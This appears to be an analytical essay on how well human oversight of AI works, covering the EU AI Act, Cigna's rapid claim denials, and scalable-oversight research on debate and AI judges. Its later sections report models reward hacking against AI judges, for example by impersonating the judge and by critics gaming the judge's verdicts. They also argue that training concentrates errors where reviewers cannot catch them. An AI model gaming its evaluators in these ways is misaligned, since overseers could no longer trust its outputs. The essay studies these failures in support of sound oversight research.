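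*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough to meet the duty. A chart can show who holds the job and perhaps who they report to, but not that the person has read the cases.

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

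Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 16%. But if 20% of false matches look so similar that they fool everybody, and each reviewer independently accepts a quarter of the rest, each will still accept 40% and both will accept 25%. The second reviewer still helps when the two share a weakness, but less. The rule also makes correct matches harder to confirm. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will fail to confirm 19%.

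EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. In these areas, a false match may lead to someone losing their freedom. Article 26 still offers some protection when police search recorded material for a suspect, because it forbids them to base a decision with adverse legal effects on the system's output alone. But it sets no standard for how thorough the additional human judgment has to be.

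### What the text leaves open

| Question | Answer in Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Who may oversee the system? | People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| How many people must check a decision? | At least two for remote biometric identification, with exceptions; no number for other systems |
| How many minutes should a case get? | No figure |
| How many cases may one person handle? | No figure |
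| What share of errors must the overseer catch? | No figure, although oversight must be effective |
| Who tests the overseer? | Nobody specified |

A general law could hardly set one caseload for loan officers, border guards and teachers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a law that covers every sector has to be vague, but criticizes Article 14 for not addressing well-known failures of oversight, such as people checking a system less carefully because it is usually right.

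The existing text might still give overseers a claim to enough time. An officer who needs ten minutes to read an application and gets one does not have "the necessary support" in any ordinary sense. The deployer's freedom to organise its resources supports the opposite reading, but the Act grants this freedom for carrying out oversight measures, so it is a weak justification for leaving too little time to carry them out. Courts have not had to choose between these readings because the duties do not apply yet.

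Providers could also set time requirements themselves. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so a provider could specify in them, as an oversight measure, that officers spend at least four minutes on each application. An officer could then review no more than 120 applications in eight hours. Some providers will be reluctant to do this because a system that needs less human labour is easier to sell.

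Technical standards may supply more detail. In early 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier noted that European standards bodies were still drafting the harmonised standards meant to help companies comply, and proposed that these standards refer to current research on automation bias. In November 2026, McClune still complained in an opinion article, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly how to provide or enforce the required oversight.

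### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

American health insurance shows what can happen when a rule specifies the reviewer's credentials but not how long they must spend on the review. Many states require an insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews.

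Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which the company considers the test or treatment appropriate. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the denial. According to company documents, these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

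At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors' full-time work for the two months. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, according to an internal scorecard. Even a doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each.

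Cost helps explain the speed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without review. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, it estimated it would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so a full review of each denial would have cost more than it saved.

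Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. Both reviewers had referred to his records, so access to them was not enough by itself to reverse the denial. The outside reviewer's independence may also have mattered.

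Appeals can't make up for hasty reviews if few people use them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If patients with wrongly denied claims appealed at that rate, 95% of the wrong denials would stand.

### The company's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was biased and incomplete, and that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to help decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

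Cigna gives its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case. It says the medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It argues that they can do this efficiently because the policies already reflect medical research, and that they can reverse a denial if the patient supplies more information on appeal.

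This is a reasonable argument for short reviews of simple cases. If a policy covers a test for only three diagnoses and the claim lists a fourth, a doctor may have little to add. But then the quality of the decision depends almost entirely on the policy's list, and a quick signature does not protect against a mistake in it. A diagnosis code may also leave out the reason the test made sense for that patient.

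Six patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for benefits under their health plans and removed three of them from the case. He let some of the others pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and broken California's law on unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge did not decide whether those claims were true.

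By August 2026, two of the six plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing written arguments on whether the patients can represent other members, and the trial was already scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The plaintiffs have not yet proved at trial that the 1.2-second figure is correct or that reviews so short break the law.

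California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, tightened the state's rules by prohibiting health insurers' software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools", so a system is not exempt merely because it isn't called an algorithm. The patients suing Cigna rely on an older provision that already reserved these decisions for licensed professionals.

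SB 1120 sets no minimum time either, but its list of what a reviewer must consider has a similar effect, because nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Other laws could also specify the evidence an overseer must examine, without setting a caseload for every occupation. An inspector would still need a way to check whether the overseer had examined it, such as a log of opened files.

### Oversight that legitimises a flawed system

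Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, which suggested that somebody had made a medical judgment. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) warns of a similar effect in the public sector. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do a job that, according to the evidence, people can't do reliably. The policies can also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of human oversight reassures the public without fixing the system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the person who approved the decision, even if that person chose neither the system nor the workload.

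Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for either a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a profitable loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

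About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair system's.

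Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

But they often did not follow the systems' recommendations. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers conclude that the professionals showed more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, than automation bias. The generic system still shifted their choices against women, compared with decisions people made without it. They probably discriminated less than the system would have alone, since it favoured men so strongly.

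EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from haste, because the researchers didn't vary the workload. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, which more time might not change. An employee can meet every requirement in Article 26(2) and still approve discrimination because the employer seems to want it. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

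Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using it and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which controls staffing and workload, instead of on the employee who oversees the algorithm.

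The proposal could leave an agency using a worse process for years, because a thorough test can take that long, as the Swedish screening trial did. The professionals who decided without AI also discriminated, so a fair test would compare the new arrangement with the existing one, not with a faultless one.

The test would also have to resemble the job. An agency might satisfy a loosely worded rule by having each participant make 12 decisions with no queue, then give its staff 200 cases a day. Green's proposal would offer more protection if the agency had to state the caseload it had tested and seek approval again before raising it.

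## Arguments for designing around the expert, the operator or both

Designers of oversight methods have to choose between assuming an expert with ample time and assuming an operator doing routine work. An agency that had to prove its oversight worked would face the same choice. It could test hired specialists, giving them a morning per case, or it could observe its own staff on an ordinary day.

### A few expensive judgments

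One argument for designing around experts is that training may need far fewer human judgments than use does. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a common view among safety researchers that a few thousand samples of feedback are roughly enough. If a developer collects 5,000 judgments and pays a specialist for three hours on each, the work takes 15,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. If the finished model produces a million outputs a day, checking each for one minute would take nearly 17,000 hours every day.

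Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train them might be with more careful judgments and "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use now. Shlegeris presents this as a neglected possibility and asks for research on how the balance between quality and quantity changes as models grow. One of the researchers behind doubly-efficient debate agreed in a comment that oversight is largely a matter of cost, but added that obfuscated arguments bring back other kinds of difficulty.

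Users benefit from the experts' careful evaluations because the reward model learns the experts' standards and is then used to train the language model. For example, a lawyer might spend an afternoon finding that a piece of advice relies on an overturned case. If training works well, the language model stops relying on overturned cases, even in conversations no lawyer reads.

Experts can also evaluate more work in the same time when they check narrow claims. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science judged specific alleged errors in long mathematical solutions. They could often check a counterexample or a single invalid step even when checking the whole solution would have taken too long.

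However, a model can also generalise from the experts' mistakes. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, using either the true answers or the verdicts of an AI judge. Cutting the number of problems to a fifth reduced a model's ability to solve new problems much more than its ability to get the judge's approval on them. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any question, whereas a mathematical technique works on only some. If the same is true of experts, a blind spot that affects a few hundred of the 5,000 judgments could shape the model's behaviour everywhere.

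### When experts disagree

Expensive judgments are worth the money only if experts tend to reach the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this in AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years' experience in the field scored AI-written proposals. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held with "strong" confidence after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the total.

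Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The estimate often combines scores from two different people, which probably makes it slightly low. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, those scores matched the label 83% of the time.

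These figures come from cases chosen for being clear. If two researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time, and the 53% agreement in the unfiltered data means each is right only about 62% of the time.

However, the researchers had only ten minutes per proposal, since they spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each set of 15. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that nobody could form a considered opinion that quickly. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had twice as long per question. *TASTE* therefore shows how experts judge in a hurry and gives only indirect evidence about three-hour judgments.

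Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time to read could prevent many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Three hours might narrow the differences in expectations, but would do little to change how people weigh the criteria.

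Experts may agree and still be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of AISI, considers a plan in which AI agents do the research that shows whether the next, more capable model is safe. It argues that training on human approval concentrates an agent's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose that in 1,000 outputs, a model makes 100 errors of a familiar kind, which experts catch 90% of the time, and ten of an unfamiliar kind, which they catch 20% of the time. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often experts catch it, ten familiar errors and eight unfamiliar ones remain. The model now makes 18 errors instead of 110, but the same experts would catch only 59% of them, down from 84%. A busy operator who later reviews the model's work would face this harder mix of errors.

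Some of the remaining errors may be simple. In one of the paper's examples, an agent designs a test for deception and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could correct this in seconds, but human researchers seldom make this mistake, so reviewers may not think to look for it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect careful selection and training of judges to help but not to be enough, because some questions are beyond human judgment. They argue for this but measure none of these effects. The nearest evidence is Wen and colleagues' experiment, where evaluators missed more errors after the model was trained, even though the judgments used in training came from people with no time limit. Bowkis and colleagues' argument counts against relying on experts alone, but it gives no reason to prefer hurried raters, who would leave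 more errors of both kinds.

### AI judges and who checks them

A training run needs far more verdicts on outputs than specialists can give, so a developer may have an AI judge give most of them. An AI judge has no backlog or other duties, so if it were reliable, evaluators' time would no longer limit training, and the few human experts could concentrate on checking the judge.

The Google DeepMind researchers had a weak judge score a model that soon became better at mathematics than the judge. The model improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its scores kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, the model was impersonating the judge or an opponent in almost all of its answers. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so an AI judge can stop checking properly without being tired.

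Adding an AI critic, which the researchers also trained, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the latter two. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training went on, which matters more in practice because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

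The researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing a judge in a hurry. The weakened judge was easier to fool. Letting the model answer the critic restored most of the lost accuracy, but this extra round did not help the ordinary judge.

A critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained models on competition mathematics with a similar debate. The solutions became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The published results come from a single run for each version.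 The judge's verdicts became less trustworthy, but the training may still have served its purpose, since a user would receive only the solution.

Two other studies looked at debate without training the models. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), researchers generated many answers to each question and picked those the judge liked best. On programming problems, picking more aggressively made the chosen answers less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Letting the answerer reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions.

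In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three of them, a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Debate can even make a weak judge less accurate, as it did with Carro and colleagues' small AI judge. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about Elasky and colleagues' work, objected that the study's setup was a grader with extra help rather than a real contest, and the researchers accepted that their version of debate was not adversarial.

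Somebody still has to check the judge. Wells and colleagues assume that developers will adjust it to match human verdicts on a necessarily small set of debates. Anthropic (2023) described a design that trains the judge extensively on questions with known answers, but a judge that does well on those may do badly on questions whose answers nobody can check. On the research proposals in *TASTE*, the best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

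Regular audits by experts would be practical. If specialists spent half an hour on each of 200 verdicts, the audit would take 100 hours. A judge whose error rate had doubled from 5% to 10% would have about 20 wrong verdicts in the sample instead of ten, enough to cause concern. But a judge trained on experts' verdicts will share some of their blind spots, and the same experts cannot find those by checking its work. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers could tell that the rising scores were false only because they had the true answers. They also caution that their judge and the model it scored had a similar design, so people who oversee a far more capable AI system may fail in other ways.

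### The person who will do the work

However good the training, people will still approve some outputs in use. The argument for designing around the busy operator is that a safeguard is only as good as the person who performs it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality. If V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewer time available, then proper review is possible only if

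V × L ≤ C.

A reviewer who receives 200 outputs a day and needs ten minutes to review each one properly would need 2,000 minutes, but an eight-hour day has only 480. Hiring someone more skilled helps only if that person can do a proper review faster. The paper argues that if the workload stays above what reviewers can handle, the institution will still claim to review everything without properly doing so.

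*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. After such promotions, examiners search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, but the better examiners are probably the ones promoted, and their extra experience did not prevent the decline. This is some of the clearest evidence that skilled reviewers approve more when they have less time.

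People who oversee coding agents take shortcuts for the same reason. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers treated an agent's plan as a description of what it had done and passing tests as evidence that its code was correct, and skimmed most of the rest. The paper describes this as a necessary way of coping rather than laziness. If so, telling developers to be more careful will not change much, and a method that relies on thorough reading will fail in ordinary use. Relying on tests can let defects through, as when Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left silent defects in code that had passed its tests.

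Supporters of designing for the hurried overseer can also argue that doing so loses nothing, because a careful overseer can do everything a hurried one can and more. This is true if the method only removes wasted effort, as when a hospital stops sending repeated drug alerts, but the argument can fail if the method also removes information.

In the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers acknowledge that it also keeps the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. A careful judge might need that explanation. The researchers also had the model write solutions as short numbered steps to make them easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than with ordinary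 solutions.

Dividing a case into small pieces can hide how the pieces are related. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a hypothetical set of ten research papers that each conclude that a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, someone who reviews one summary at a time may reasonably approve every one. Only someone who sees them together can notice the shared assumption, which makes the ten papers little stronger as evidence than one.

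AI assistance can make even skilled overseers less accurate. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing practised raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them do worse on difficult sentences. A method that works for hurried beginners therefore needs a separate test with careful experts. One safeguard is to show the operator a summary first, keep the full record available, and let the operator pass doubtful cases to someone with time to read it.

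### Making the overseer part of the method

The third position is that the quality of an oversight method depends on who uses it. The designer would therefore state the conditions under which the method works, namely the overseer's skill, the minutes per case, the cases per shift and the share of cases that contain errors. The designer would test the method across a range of these conditions and report where it stops working.

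Shlegeris asks for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists what determines whether an overseer can intervene, including how often they must intervene, how much effort it takes and how urgent the case is.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to translate patients' take-home instructions, and a bilingual nurse checks each translation. The figures below are invented.

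| Part of the specification | Value |
|---|---|
| Overseer | Ward nurse, fluent in both languages, with two hours' training on typical translation errors |
| Time per letter | 4 minutes |
| Letters per shift | Up to 20, alongside ordinary ward duties |
| Letters with a harmful error | About 2% |
| Authority | The nurse can hold any letter without a manager's permission |
| Escalation | A professional translator answers within two hours |
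| Required performance | At least 80% of harmful errors caught, and no more than 10% of good letters held |

The two-hour limit reflects Shlegeris's point that oversight can fail by being too slow as well as by handling too few cases. Even a perfect translation is no use to a patient who has already gone home. The hospital then tests the nurses, and a translator for comparison, under several conditions.

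| Reviewer | Minutes per letter | Letters per shift | Harmful errors caught | Good letters held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 15 | 20 | 96% | 3% |
| Nurse | 8 | 10 | 90% | 6% |
| Nurse | 4 | 20 | 82% | 8% |
| Nurse | 4 | 40 | 71% | 9% |
| Nurse | 2 | 40 | 55% | 7% |

The method passes with 20 letters per nurse and fails with 40, even when the nurse has four minutes for each. If the ward sends out 40 letters a day, one nurse spending two minutes per letter would miss a harmful error about every three days. Two nurses checking 20 letters each, at four minutes per letter, would miss one about every week, but this would take another 80 minutes of nursing time a day. A manager can weigh that extra time against the harm, but couldn't if the supplier had reported only the translator's 96%.

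Such a test would need around 100 harmful errors in each condition to measure a hit rate of 82% to within about eight percentage points. At the real error rate of 2%, that means 5,000 letters per condition, or 250 shifts of 20 letters. Even then, a result of 82% would not show that the true rate is above 80%. The hospital could plant errors in 10% of letters and finish each condition in 50 shifts, but people tend to catch more errors when errors are common, so the test would overstate the hit rate. A reasonable compromise is to compare the conditions at 10%, then repeat only the chosen one at 2%.

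The specification also goes out of date. If a better model makes harmful errors in only 0.2% of letters, nurses will see them so rarely that they may catch a smaller share. Patients would probably still be safer overall, but the hospital could no longer rely on the 82%.

A harder problem with planted errors is that somebody had to think of them. If the argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is right, the model's own errors will increasingly be ones that nobody thinks of, and the test will overstate how many the nurses catch. Having a translator recheck five approved letters a week would turn up only about one harmful error a year, because at the tested rates about one approved letter in 280 would contain one. The hospital would learn more by collecting the mistakes that patients and pharmacists report and planting similar ones in the next test.
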